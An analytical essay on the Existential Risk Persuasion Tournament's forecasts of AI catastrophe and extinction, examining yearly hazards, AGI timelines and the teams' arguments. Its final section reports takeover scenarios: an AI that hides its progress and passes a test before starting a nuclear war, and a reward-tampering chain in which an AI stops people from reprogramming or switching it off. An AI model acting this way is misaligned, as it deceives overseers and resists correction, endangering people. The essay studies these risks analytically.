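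The danger might also come from a single event. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that make sense as a yearly chance from risks tied to a one-time event, and estimates the risk of AI disaster per event as well as over ten and fifty years. An asteroid impact, for example, has a yearly chance of happening and a separate chance of killing everyone if it does. If the danger from AI comes mainly when somebody first builds a system of a certain power, the risk in any year is roughly the chance that this happens in that year multiplied by the chance that it ends in disaster, so the risk peaks when the invention is most likely.

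So a flat hazard can come from someone who doesn't believe the danger is steady. A forecaster might be certain that the invention will come between 2031 and 2100, consider every year in that range equally likely, and give the invention a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrives. Her hazard would rise only from 0.14% a year to 0.16%. She expects the danger to last only a moment, but because she doesn't know when that moment will come, her forecasts would look almost like those for a steady danger such as an asteroid strike.

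### Why three dates cannot separate the explanations

Forecasters with very different beliefs can also give identical answers. The three invented forecasters below all give the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, which are 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100.

Clara thinks that AI will be dangerous for a long time but that engineers will slowly make it safer. She puts the yearly risk at 0.24% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.15% after that.

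David thinks the danger comes from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any work a person can, and he gives that arrival a one-off 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. He puts the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 at 1.75%, by 2050 at 25% and by 2100 at 60%. Multiplying each of these by 20% gives the experts' median forecasts of a catastrophe by those years, which are 0.35%, 5% and 12%.

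Elif doesn't know whether AI will turn out to be dangerous. She gives an 18% chance that after 2030 it poses a constant 1.5% risk of catastrophe each year, and an 82% chance that it poses none. Together with a 0.35% risk before 2031, this gives a cumulative probability of 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100.

Elif's hazard falls from 0.27% a year at the start of 2031 to 0.11% at the end of 2100, although nobody in her account makes AI safer. It falls because she becomes less confident that AI is dangerous. A dangerous AI would probably have caused a catastrophe by 2100, so each year without one is some evidence that AI is harmless. If there has been no catastrophe, her probability that AI is dangerous falls from 18% to 14% by the end of 2050 and to 7% by the end of 2100.

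The three would disagree as soon as they had evidence to learn from. Suppose AGI arrived in 2040 and no catastrophe had followed by the end of 2050. David would consider the danger over, while Clara would still put it at 0.15% a year and Elif at 0.21%. Their advice would differ too. David would concentrate all precautions before AGI arrived, while Elif would keep them in place long after AI had begun to look safe. Forecasts for the XPT's three dates can't show whether the experts were more like David, Clara or Elif.

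Surviving to 2100 would be strong evidence against a forecast only if the forecast put the risk high. Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten that survival would be little evidence for or against either group, since one gave extinction a 3% chance and the other about 0.4%. Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would, after surviving to 2100, still give the higher one a 49.3% chance of being right. Elif would learn much more from survival, because the dangerous kind of AI she considers has a 65% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2031 and 2100.

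Forecasts for only three dates also can't show when the yearly risk peaks. The experts' medians imply an average risk of 0.24% a year for 2031–2050, which could mean a steady risk, or 2.4% in each of 2031 and 2032 and none for the next eighteen years. The most dangerous year could also fall after 2050. If all the risk the medians imply for 2051–2100 fell in the first ten years, it would average 0.77% a year in that decade, about three times the average for 2031–2050. The medians show only that the average yearly risk is highest in 2031–2050, and showing more would have required a forecast for 2040 or 2060.

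### How firm the shapes are

Small changes in the medians would remove the decline in yearly risk after 2050. The superforecasters' yearly risk of catastrophe would have stayed level if their median for 2100 had been 2.5% instead of 2.13%. The experts' yearly risk of extinction would have stayed level with a median for 2100 of about 3.7% instead of 3%, and their yearly risk of catastrophe with 15.7% instead of 12%. Only about 30 experts answered, so a few different answers could have moved their medians much of that distance. The rise in the superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction after 2050 is less sensitive to such changes. Their median for 2100 would have had to be about 0.10% instead of 0.38% to remove it.

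The peaks also depend on the forecasts for 2030. Without those forecasts, there would be only two periods to compare.

| Average hazard per year (calculated) | 2022–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.026% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.18% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0011% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.039% | 0.039% |

On this division, the superforecasters' yearly risk of catastrophe rises slightly, the experts' yearly risk of extinction is flat, and only the experts' yearly risk of catastrophe still falls. The evidence for a peak therefore comes mostly from participants' very low forecasts for the first eight years.

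The forecasters may have given low numbers for 2030 for reasons unrelated to AI. The organisers used reciprocal scoring only for dates after 2030, so the sharp rise in yearly risk coincides with a change in how forecasters were rewarded. Nobody could collect on a correct prediction of extinction, so the most profitable answer for 2030 would be zero, whatever the forecaster believed.

The superforecasters' forecasts for other dangers give a rough test of this, since the same people answered them for the same dates.

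| Superforecasters' average hazard per year (calculated) | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Catastrophe from natural causes | 0.00032% | 0.00062% | 0.00070% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.00012% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.000049% | 0.000050% | 0.000058% |

The superforecasters expected AI to become much more dangerous after 2030. Their AI hazards rise by factors of 30 and 120, far too much to be explained by distortions from rewards, rounding or the use of medians. The forecasts for natural risks give an estimate of those distortions, because asteroids and volcanoes will not become more frequent after 2030. The hazard for extinction from natural causes is almost flat, but the hazard for a natural catastrophe nearly doubles, which suggests that a series can be distorted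 by a factor of about two.

The same factor of two is larger than any of the declines after 2050, so those declines could easily be accidental. The superforecasters' hazard for nuclear catastrophe also falls after 2050, by a third, compared with a fifth for AI catastrophe. The decline for AI therefore doesn't need to be explained by a theory about the arrival of AGI. Their hazard for extinction rises throughout for both risks, by a factor of 10 for nuclear war and almost 600 for AI.

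The best reciprocal scorers give further reason for doubt.

| Top fifth, average hazard per year (calculated) | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 16 superforecasters | 0.00012% | 0.023% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, 5 experts | 0.0037% | 0.024% | 0.051% |
| Extinction, 16 superforecasters | 0.000012% | 0.00010% | 0.0017% |
| Extinction, 5 experts | 0.000037% | 0.0040% | 0.0032% |

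The five experts' catastrophe hazard more than doubles after 2050, while the hazard for all AI experts falls by over a third. The sixteen superforecasters' catastrophe hazard also rises. Only the five experts' extinction hazard still has the peak. Five people are a small sample, but the peak clearly does not appear in every subgroup.

### After 2100

The postmortem survey gives a rough idea of the risk between 2100 and 2200. FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar reports that, under this assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' medians were 6% and 7%.

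These answers imply a hazard for 2101–2200 of 0.020% a year for the superforecasters and 0.011% for the experts. Before 2100, on the same assumption, the averages are 0.013% and 0.079%. So the experts' medians put most of the danger in the decades around AGI's arrival, as David would, while the superforecasters' medians imply a risk that keeps growing. Taken literally, the superforecasters' answers make the twenty-second century about twice as dangerous per year as the experts' do.

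That last result is weak. Only 23 experts answered, and their hazard would have doubled if their median by 2200 had been 8% instead of 7%. FRI also asked the question with transformative AI in place of AGI, defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous high. In that version the experts' medians were 3% and 5%, which imply 0.021% a year after 2100. The superforecasters' medians were again 1% and 3%, so the difference between the groups disappears. The wording also covered extinction from any cause, so some answers may include nuclear war or disease.

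### Medians and individual forecasters

These yearly risks are all calculated from group medians, which can change between 2030, 2050 and 2100 in a different pattern from most members' own forecasts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard 2031–2050 | Hazard 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0% | 1% | 4% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Second forecaster | 0% | 4% | 15% | 0.20% | 0.24% |
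| Third forecaster | 0% | 6% | 7% | 0.31% | 0.02% |
| Group median | 0% | 4% | 7% | 0.20% | 0.06% |

The medians imply that the hazard falls by more than two-thirds after 2050, but two of the three forecasters expect it to rise. The median for 2050 comes from the second forecaster and the median for 2100 from the third, so the calculation combines their forecasts into a view that nobody in the group holds. Averages also misleadingly imply a falling hazard. The average forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are 0%, 3.7% and 8.7%, which put the hazard at 0.19% a year before 2050 and 0.11% after, because the third forecaster's steep decline outweighs the other two's modest increases.

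With about 30 experts and 88 superforecasters, a distortion this large is less likely, but the same effect could easily account for a decline of a fifth or a third. The XPT's individual forecasts could settle the matter. Anyone with that data could calculate a hazard for each person and period, then count how many people in each group expected the hazard to rise after 2050 and how many expected it to fall. Repeatedly drawing random samples of forecasters, keeping each person's three answers together, would show how much the shape depends on a few of them. Careless forecasters who rated an event less likely by a later date would also be easy to spot, because their hazards would be negative.

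Grilo's analysis uses individual forecasts, but only each person's answer for 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, so it can't show how the risk changes over time. Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This is consistent with the sharp rise in yearly risk after 2030, but it can't show whether the most worried participants expected the danger to pass after 2050.

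Each person's hazard would still be based on forecasts for only three dates, so it could not be used to tell Clara from David or Elif. Telling them apart would require a conditional question, such as the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years if AGI had already existed for twenty years without causing one. David would answer zero. Clara would give the same answer as for any other decade of that period, and Elif's answer would depend on how much the twenty years without a catastrophe had reassured her.

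## The groups' AI timelines and how much of the gap they explain

The AI experts expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did, and they also expected more harm from AI. Judging by their answers, most of the gap in risk would remain even if the two groups agreed on when AGI would be built. The difference in dates could still explain part of the gap, since AGI built in 2045 would have 50 more years to cause a disaster before 2100 than AGI built in 2095.

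### When the groups expected advanced AI

The XPT's main question about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. This meant the organisers didn't have to define AGI, but the forecasts then depended partly on Bostrom's judgment. He was born in 1973, so participants who expected AGI in the 2090s presumably had to imagine what he would have said. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the medians.

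| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so their median is one person's forecast. The larger group of experts from all fields gave almost the same figures for 2050 and 2100, which is mildly reassuring, though that group includes the five. For 2030, the five gave a probability three times that of experts overall.

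Another XPT question asked for the year in which "advanced AI" would first exist. To qualify, a single publicly known system had to have four abilities:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine.
- It answers questions well across diverse fields of expertise.
- It does well on interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks.
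- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median year was 2060, and the median of the nine AI experts who answered was 2046. Participants also gave an early year, with a 5% chance that the date would fall before it, and a late year, with a 5% chance that the date would fall after it. The median early and late years were 2035 and 2120 for the superforecasters, and 2029 and 2100 for the AI experts. Both groups were very unsure of the date, and their ranges overlap from 2035 to 2100.

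Participants expected these four abilities to arrive before AGI. If the Bostrom forecasts rise in a straight line between the dates FRI asked about, the superforecasters' probability reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their median date for advanced AI, and the AI experts' reaches 50% in about 2055, 9 years after theirs (calculated).

The superforecasters' dates were late compared with other forecasts of the time. When the XPT closed, Metaculus users expected an AI system to meet a weaker set of criteria by 2028 and a stricter set by 2040. Earlier surveys of machine-learning researchers had put the date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that beat people at every task, between 2060 and 2068. So the superforecasters expected a fairly modest milestone at about the time the researchers expected a much harder one.

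The Bostrom forecasts limit how much of the gap timelines can explain. Under the simplifying assumption that AI can cause extinction only after AGI exists, the risk by 2100 is the chance of AGI by 2100 multiplied by the chance that AGI leads to extinction by that date. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its AGI forecast puts the second chance at 0.5% for the superforecasters (0.38% divided by 74.8%) and 3.4% for the experts (3% divided by 87%). If the superforecasters raised their AGI forecast to 87% and changed nothing else, their extinction risk would rise from 0.38% to 0.44%, still far below the experts' 3%.

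By the same calculation, timelines explain only slightly more of the gap for 2050. The experts' AGI probability is 2.2 times the superforecasters', but their extinction risk is 37 times as high. Alexander similarly concluded in Astral Codex Ten that most participants agreed AGI would arrive by 2100 and mainly disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

This simple version does not account for when within the period AGI arrives, although AGI that arrived in 2099 would have much less time to do harm by 2100 than AGI that arrived in 2051.

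### A delay between AGI and harm

If AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, and any harm came soon after, extinction risk would rise in proportion to the probability of AGI. Each group's 2050 forecast would then be the same share of its 2100 forecast for extinction risk as for AGI, but the forecasts do not follow this pattern.

| Share of the 2100 probability reached by 2050 (calculated) | Superforecasters | AI experts |
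|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 27% | 53% |
| AI catastrophe | 34% | 42% |
| AI extinction | 8% | 37% |

In both groups, the extinction risk comes later than AGI. One way to produce this pattern is a delay. Let *A*(*t*) be the chance that AGI exists by year *t*, and suppose AGI has a fixed chance *q* of causing extinction exactly *L* years after it arrives. The extinction risk by year *t* is then *q* × *A*(*t* − *L*), and the share of it reached by 2050 is

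*A*(2050 − *L*) / *A*(2100 − *L*)

The chance *q* cancels out, so the delay can be calculated without knowing how dangerous AGI is. Linear interpolation between the Bostrom forecasts gives a delay of about 16 years for the superforecasters (a share of 8%) and about 9 years for the experts (a share of 37%).

A delay of that length would mean that people live alongside AGI for a decade or more before it kills nearly everyone. This could happen if the first AGI were no more capable than a competent person and a much stronger successor did the killing. An AI might also need robots, factories and control of armed forces before it could survive without people, and those take time to acquire. A government that expected a 16-year delay could hope for warning signs during it. If the delay were only a few months, the government would have to rely on precautions it had already taken.

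The delay between AGI and extinction also affects how much an earlier AGI date would change the risk by 2100. If the delay is 16 years, only AGI that arrives by 2084 can cause extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a 57% chance of AGI by 2084, compared with 75% by 2100. The experts' shorter delay gives them an 80% chance of AGI early enough to cause extinction by 2100. Adjusting for the delay therefore raises the ratio between the two groups' AGI forecasts from 1.2 to 1.4, but their extinction forecasts differ by a factor of 8, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

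But the shares would look the same if there were no delay and AGI became more dangerous the later it arrived. On that reading, the superforecasters gave AGI about a 0.15% chance of causing extinction if it arrived by 2050, and about a 0.64% chance if it arrived between 2051 and 2100. Perhaps they thought an AGI that arrived in the 2080s would control far more of the economy than an earlier one. Many people who worry about AI believe the opposite, that early AGI is more dangerous because researchers will have had less time to make it safe. In 80,000 Hours, Karger describes a later FRI study in which sceptics and worried participants both gave powerful AI by 2100 a probability of about 90% but disagreed about when harm would come. This result fits a difference in the expected delay between AI's arrival and harm at least as well as a difference in expected arrival dates.

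The superforecasters' forecasts show no delay between AGI and catastrophe. By 2050, their catastrophe risk has reached 34% of its 2100 value, and their AGI probability only 27% of its 2100 value. Taken literally, these figures put the catastrophe before the AGI that causes it. The likely explanation is that killing a tenth of humanity doesn't require AGI. A fairly limited system could release a pathogen or help to start a nuclear war. Some of the catastrophe risk therefore comes before AGI, which offsets any delay afterwards.

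The difference between 34% and 27% is also small. If the superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2050 had been 0.58% instead of 0.73%, the two shares would have been equal. The two questions were also not answered by the same set of people, as 88 superforecasters forecast catastrophe and at most 32 forecast Bostrom's opinion. Among the experts, about 30 forecast the risks and five forecast AGI. The experts' catastrophe forecast implies a delay of six or seven years, but a different answer from one of those five could change that a lot. The superforecasters' extinction forecast is the strongest evidence of a delay, because its share of 8% is far below 27%.

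### Exchanging the timelines

The postmortem survey can show directly how participants' fears depended on their timelines, which the XPT can't because it had no conditional questions. Participants estimated the chance of AGI by 2070 and the chance of human extinction if AGI had arrived by then. They answered without team discussion. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's XPT forecasts.

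| | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no condition (XPT) | 0.225% | 2% |

The unconditional figures are lower than the tournament's headline medians of 0.38% and 3% because they leave out people who didn't take the survey. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, FRI's working paper compares the superforecasters' 1% forecast, conditional on AGI by 2070, with the 0.38% median for all superforecasters, which is a 2.6-fold increase. Among superforecasters who answered both questions, the increase was 4.4-fold. The AI experts' forecast tripled under the same condition.

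These answers make it possible to give each group the other's timeline while leaving its other beliefs alone. Let *p* be the chance of AGI by 2070, *c* the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by then, and *r* the risk if it doesn't. The total risk *U* is

*U* = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

The survey gives *p* and *c*, and the XPT forecasts give *U*, so only *r* has to be calculated. For the superforecasters, cases with AGI by 2070 contribute 13% of 1%, or 0.13%, to the total of 0.225%. The other 0.095% comes from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, so *r* is about 0.11%. For the experts, cases with AGI by 2070 contribute 20% of 6%, or 1.2%, to the total of 2%. The other 0.8% comes from the 80% of cases without AGI by 2070, so *r* is 1%.

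The superforecasters' total with the experts' timeline is 20% of 1% plus 80% of 0.11%, or 0.29%. The experts' total with the superforecasters' timeline is 13% of 6% plus 87% of 1%, or 1.65%. The table below gives these results and the two extremes. All entries except 0.225%, 2%, 1% and 6% in the AGI row are calculated.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' beliefs about harm | AI experts' beliefs about harm |
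|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' timeline (13%) | 0.225% | 1.65% |
| Experts' timeline (20%) | 0.29% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 certain | 1% | 6% |
| No AGI by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |

The groups' risk estimates differ by 1.8 percentage points. About 97% of that gap would remain if the superforecasters accepted the experts' timeline, and 80% would remain if the experts accepted the superforecasters' timeline. In either case, the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' would fall from 9 to about 7.

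Exchanging timelines changes the risk so little because the two groups' probabilities of AGI by 2070 differ by only 7 percentage points. The change in risk is that difference multiplied by *c* − *r*, the extra risk that AGI by 2070 brings. This comes to 0.06 points for the superforecasters (7% of 0.89 points) and 0.35 points for the experts (7% of 5 points).

A change in timelines alone would not bring the superforecasters up to the experts' 2%, because they would put the risk of extinction at only 1% even if they were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070. Experts who were certain that it would not arrive by then would still put the risk at 1%, more than four times the superforecasters' overall figure. The experts' forecast is 6 times the superforecasters' if AGI arrives by 2070 and 9 times if it doesn't. The forecasts without AGI by 2070 cover disasters from weaker systems, but also AGI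 that arrives between 2071 and 2100, so different timelines may still explain part of the ninefold gap.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would be this century. This can be consistent with a calculation in which timelines account for between 3% and 20% of the gap, because how powerful AI becomes is a wider question than whether AGI arrives by 2070. An expert asked to assume AGI might imagine systems that soon surpass all human scientists, while a superforecaster might imagine AI that does office work cheaply. Their risk estimates would then differ because they expected different systems, but the calculation would count this as a disagreement about harm.

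### How firm the calculation is

The calculation is more reliable for the superforecasters than for the experts. Giving the superforecasters the experts' timeline can't raise their risk above 1%, whatever that timeline really is. The drop in the experts' risk to 1.65% depends much more on their 20% median for AGI, which comes from 23 people. If that median had been 29%, with the other answers unchanged, AGI by 2070 would account for most of their 2% risk. The superforecasters' timeline would then cut the experts' total to about 1.1%, removing half of the gap in percentage points. A median of 29% is plausible, since experts from all fields gave 25%. The experts' risk would still be about five times the superforecasters'.

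There is also a problem with multiplying medians. The following invented group has three members.

| | Chance of AGI | Extinction risk given AGI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Median | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

Multiplying the median chance of AGI by the median risk gives 0.1%, ten times the median of the three products. The error arises because one person gives high answers to both questions, as people who worry about AI might. Anyone with the individual survey answers could avoid it by calculating *r* for each participant and swapping timelines person by person. An even simpler method would be to compare the extinction forecasts of superforecasters and experts who gave similar probabilities of AGI by 2070.

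OpenAI released ChatGPT after the tournament closed but early in the survey period, so all the total risks predate ChatGPT, while some of the timelines and conditional risks came after it. If ChatGPT alarmed people, the totals are too low to match the survey answers. If the superforecasters' total had risen from 0.225% to 0.3% by the time they took the survey, their risk without AGI by 2070 would be 0.20% instead of 0.11%. Using the experts' timeline would then still raise the superforecasters' total by about 0.06 points, from 0.3% to 0.36%.

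A more awkward problem is that the survey's extinction questions covered extinction from any cause, not only from AI. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from all fields. In the survey, the superforecasters and the AI experts also gave 1% and 6%, respectively, on the assumption of AGI by 2070. If participants took the survey question literally, their answers would mean that AGI adds nothing to the total danger. More probably, they answered about AI, as FRI assumes. If some of them included nuclear war and disease, the groups' actual estimates of the risk from AI, given AGI by 2070, are below 1% and 6%, and exchanging timelines would matter even less.

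### What participants meant by AGI

The timelines themselves are the largest uncertainty. On the Bostrom question, superforecasters who also took the survey gave AGI by 2050 a median probability of 21%. In the survey, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 13%. The AI experts gave 46% by 2050 and 20% by 2070. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, so either participants had different things in mind or the way FRI asked the questions greatly affected their answers.

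The definitions of AGI probably explain much of the difference. Bostrom could affirm that AGI exists based on a system in a laboratory. The survey's AGI has to be cheap and able to replace human labour fully, which might include plumbing and nursing, unless AI transforms the world as much in some other way. The respondents also differed, since only about 30 of the 78 superforecasters and five of the 23 AI experts had answered the Bostrom question. Forecasters more interested in AI may have been more willing to answer it.

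AGI in Bostrom's sense and AGI in the survey's sense aren't interchangeable in the calculation. Linear interpolation between the Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives a probability of AGI by 2070 of about 42% for the superforecasters and about 62% for the experts. Multiplying these by the survey's conditional risks gives 0.42% and 3.7%, which exceed the same groups' forecasts of 0.225% and 2% for AI extinction by any route. To use the Bostrom timelines, one has to assume that AGI in Bostrom's sense is much less dangerous than in the survey's.

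Even within the survey, people's answers depended on how the question was asked. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", that is, by 2072. Among experts from all fields, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these differences, and Hadshar concludes that forecasters' views appear inconsistent.

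The survey also asked about transformative AI (TAI), meaning a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous high. (A rebound from a slump would not count unless it passed the old peak by 15%.)

| By 2070 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13% | 20% |
| TAI | 3.75% | 15% |
| TAI as a share of AGI (calculated) | 29% | 75% |

If growth this fast requires AGI, the superforecasters thought a world with AGI would probably not see such growth by 2070, while the experts thought it probably would. The groups largely agreed on whether AGI will arrive but disagreed widely about its effect on the economy, which supports McCluskey's guess that they disagreed about how powerful AI will be. He recalled that skeptical forecasters pointed to the internet as a technology that had affected GDP less than people predicted.

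Timelines look more important when the comparison uses TAI instead of AGI. The experts' probability of TAI by 2070 is 4 times the superforecasters', while their extinction risk given TAI is only 3 times as high (3% compared with 1%). Extinction through early TAI is therefore 12 times as likely in the experts' forecasts, and the difference in timelines is the larger factor. But this route makes up only about a fifth of either group's total. If the groups swapped timelines, the superforecasters' total would rise to 0.32% and the experts' would fall to 1.87% (calculated), so most of the overall gap would again remain.

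Oddly, the AI experts considered TAI half as dangerous as AGI. One possible reason is that TAI requires a record year of growth, which excludes scenarios in which AI kills everyone before that growth occurs. The difference could also be noise, since there were only 23 respondents.

The TAI answers are not very reliable. The survey also asked for the chance of growth above 15% by 2100, which is the same event with thirty more years to happen. The superforecasters gave 3%, slightly less than their 3.75% for 2070. The AI experts gave 5%, a third of their 15% for 2070. Apparently they thought the event likelier when it was called "transformative AI" than when they were asked only about GDP. In the tournament itself, the five AI experts who forecast the chance of such growth by 2100 had given it 25%.

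### Cotra's model and the superforecasters' own inputs

FRI also estimated when the superforecasters should have expected TAI in another way, using a model published in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when somebody could afford the computation needed to train a transformative system. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would have taken with 2020 methods, based on "biological anchors" such as the amount of computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. The model then estimates when falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms would make the training affordable.

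The XPT asked about prices, budgets and algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023) puts the superforecasters' medians into the model and keeps Cotra's estimate of the computation required.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
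| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters expected much slower growth in spending than Cotra did, and this explains more of the difference in results than any other input. They were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithmic progress, but the XPT question was about a narrow image-recognition task, on which progress is probably easier than on TAI.

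With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 20% chance that the necessary computation is affordable by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs give 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. From the superforecasters' inputs, Hadshar derives a median date for TAI of about 2080 in one post and about 2090 in the other. The later date fits the probabilities from their inputs better. Cotra's overall median was 2050 when she published the model and 2040 by 2022, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a date in the 2050s as now implausibly late.

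With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% probability of TAI by 2070, more than nine times the 3.75% they stated. They did not necessarily believe the higher figure, because FRI doubts that they would have accepted Cotra's assumptions, especially about how much computation is enough. Cotra also defined TAI as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, rather than by a year of record growth, and being able to afford a training run doesn't mean the system has been built. Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, a model by the research organisation Epoch that estimates the computation needed from how AI systems improve with scale. It gave a 53% probability of TAI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with those of experts from all fields, who had stated 16%.

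The superforecasters' answers and inputs thus yield a wide range of timelines.

| Milestone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" with the four abilities | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% by 2050 |
| AGI, survey definition | 13% by 2070 |
| TAI, survey definition | 3.75% by 2070 |
| Computation for TAI affordable, Cotra's model | 35% by 2070 |
| TAI, Direct Approach model | 53% by 2070 |

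The superforecasters look like firm sceptics about AI if someone quotes the 3.75%, but seem to expect it within a working lifetime if someone quotes the 50% by 2060. The choice of figure makes much less difference to the extinction forecasts. If the superforecasters kept their survey answers about harm but replaced their 3.75% for TAI with the 35% from Cotra's model, their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to 0.48% (calculated). With the Direct Approach's 53%, it would be 0.62%, less than a third of the AI experts' 2%.

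## Arguments, samples and the failure to persuade

If different dates for AGI explain so little of the gap in risk, most of the disagreement must be about what AI would do once it existed. Hadshar summarises the teams' rationales, with quotations from nine teams. The rationales show which arguments people made on each side, but not how many people each argument convinced. Karger also cautioned on 80,000 Hours that research assistants had condensed a huge amount of text to find the main trends in the debate.

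### Arguments about timing

The main technical dispute was whether AGI would come from scaling, which means training existing kinds of AI system with more computation and data. Several teams with members who gave low forecasts wrote that deep learning, the method behind recent AI, has limits that scaling can't remove. On this view, AGI needs at least one scientific breakthrough, and nobody can predict when it will come. Some participants thought engineers would first have to understand the human mind much better.

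Others replied that scaling had already surprised people. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. One team expected larger models to keep gaining abilities, up to general intelligence. Another forecaster listed four systems from 2022 (PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen) and guessed that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have called them very unlikely. The forecaster argued that after such surprises, only someone with great confidence in a theory of intelligence could insist that AGI was still far off.

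These surprises show that researchers had underrated scaling, but they don't show that scaling is enough. Still, the need for a breakthrough is a much better reason for a low forecast for 2030 than for 2100, because the later date leaves 78 years for one to happen.

The teams also argued about past predictions. Those with low forecasts pointed out that enthusiasts such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted AGI too early. Two members of one team wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, because they thought him overconfident and often wrong. Others replied that recent errors ran the other way, with AI mastering particular tasks sooner than experts had expected. Both observations can be true, because people can expect AGI too soon and still underestimate next year's test scores, and neither record settles when AGI will come.

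One team made the less common argument that attackers would hold AI back. States, protesters and criminals might poison its training data or sabotage its data centres, and cryptocurrency miners might target its processors. Such attacks could cause delays, but ordinary computers have spread despite decades of them.

Too much of the debate was probably about timing. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, FRI says the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow down, and that the two groups hardly differed on how AI would score on three benchmarks in 2030. They were also not very far apart on when an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, which the experts expected by 2038 and the superforecasters by 2050.

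### Arguments about catastrophe

Arguments about whether AI could or would kill hundreds of millions of people are relevant to both the catastrophe and extinction questions, because killing nearly all of humanity requires killing at least a tenth of it.

The teams proposed many ways for AI to kill on this scale, including engineered diseases, nuclear war, control of supply chains and self-replicating nanobots. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and hides its progress. It passes a test in which it has to seize control systems and start a nuclear war, then decides to do the same for real on 1 May, when military parades provide cover.

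The sceptics answered with practical obstacles. An AI would need more than intelligence to make a new pathogen. It would also need many laboratory experiments, and perhaps the cooperation of the people it meant to kill. AI could also help the defence by speeding up work on vaccines or making a nuclear first strike harder. And an AI that tried to control mines, chip factories and robot production would need time, during which the armed forces of several nuclear powers might attack it. The counter-argument was that the defenders have to succeed every time, because a single careless developer could be enough for disaster. That is a serious point over 78 years, although failed attempts would also give the defenders warning.

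Why an AI would want to kill anyone was a separate matter. One team thought it unlikely that all AIs would have ill intent, and added that an AI that did interfere in human affairs would more probably control people than destroy them, since people are a resource. Those with higher forecasts didn't think ill intent was necessary. An AI expert on another team gave the following argument:

1. Engineers train an AI to maximise a reward, which is a number that the system receives for doing well.
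2. A capable AI finds it cheaper to tamper with the source of the reward than to do the work.
3. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the AI or switch it off.
4. The AI foresees this, and the only way to protect its reward is to stop people from interfering.

This reply answers the objection about ill intent, but step 2 assumes that a trained AI wants the reward itself. An AI might instead learn to value the work that engineers rewarded, or it might not learn any goal that definite. In either case, steps 3 and 4 would not follow.

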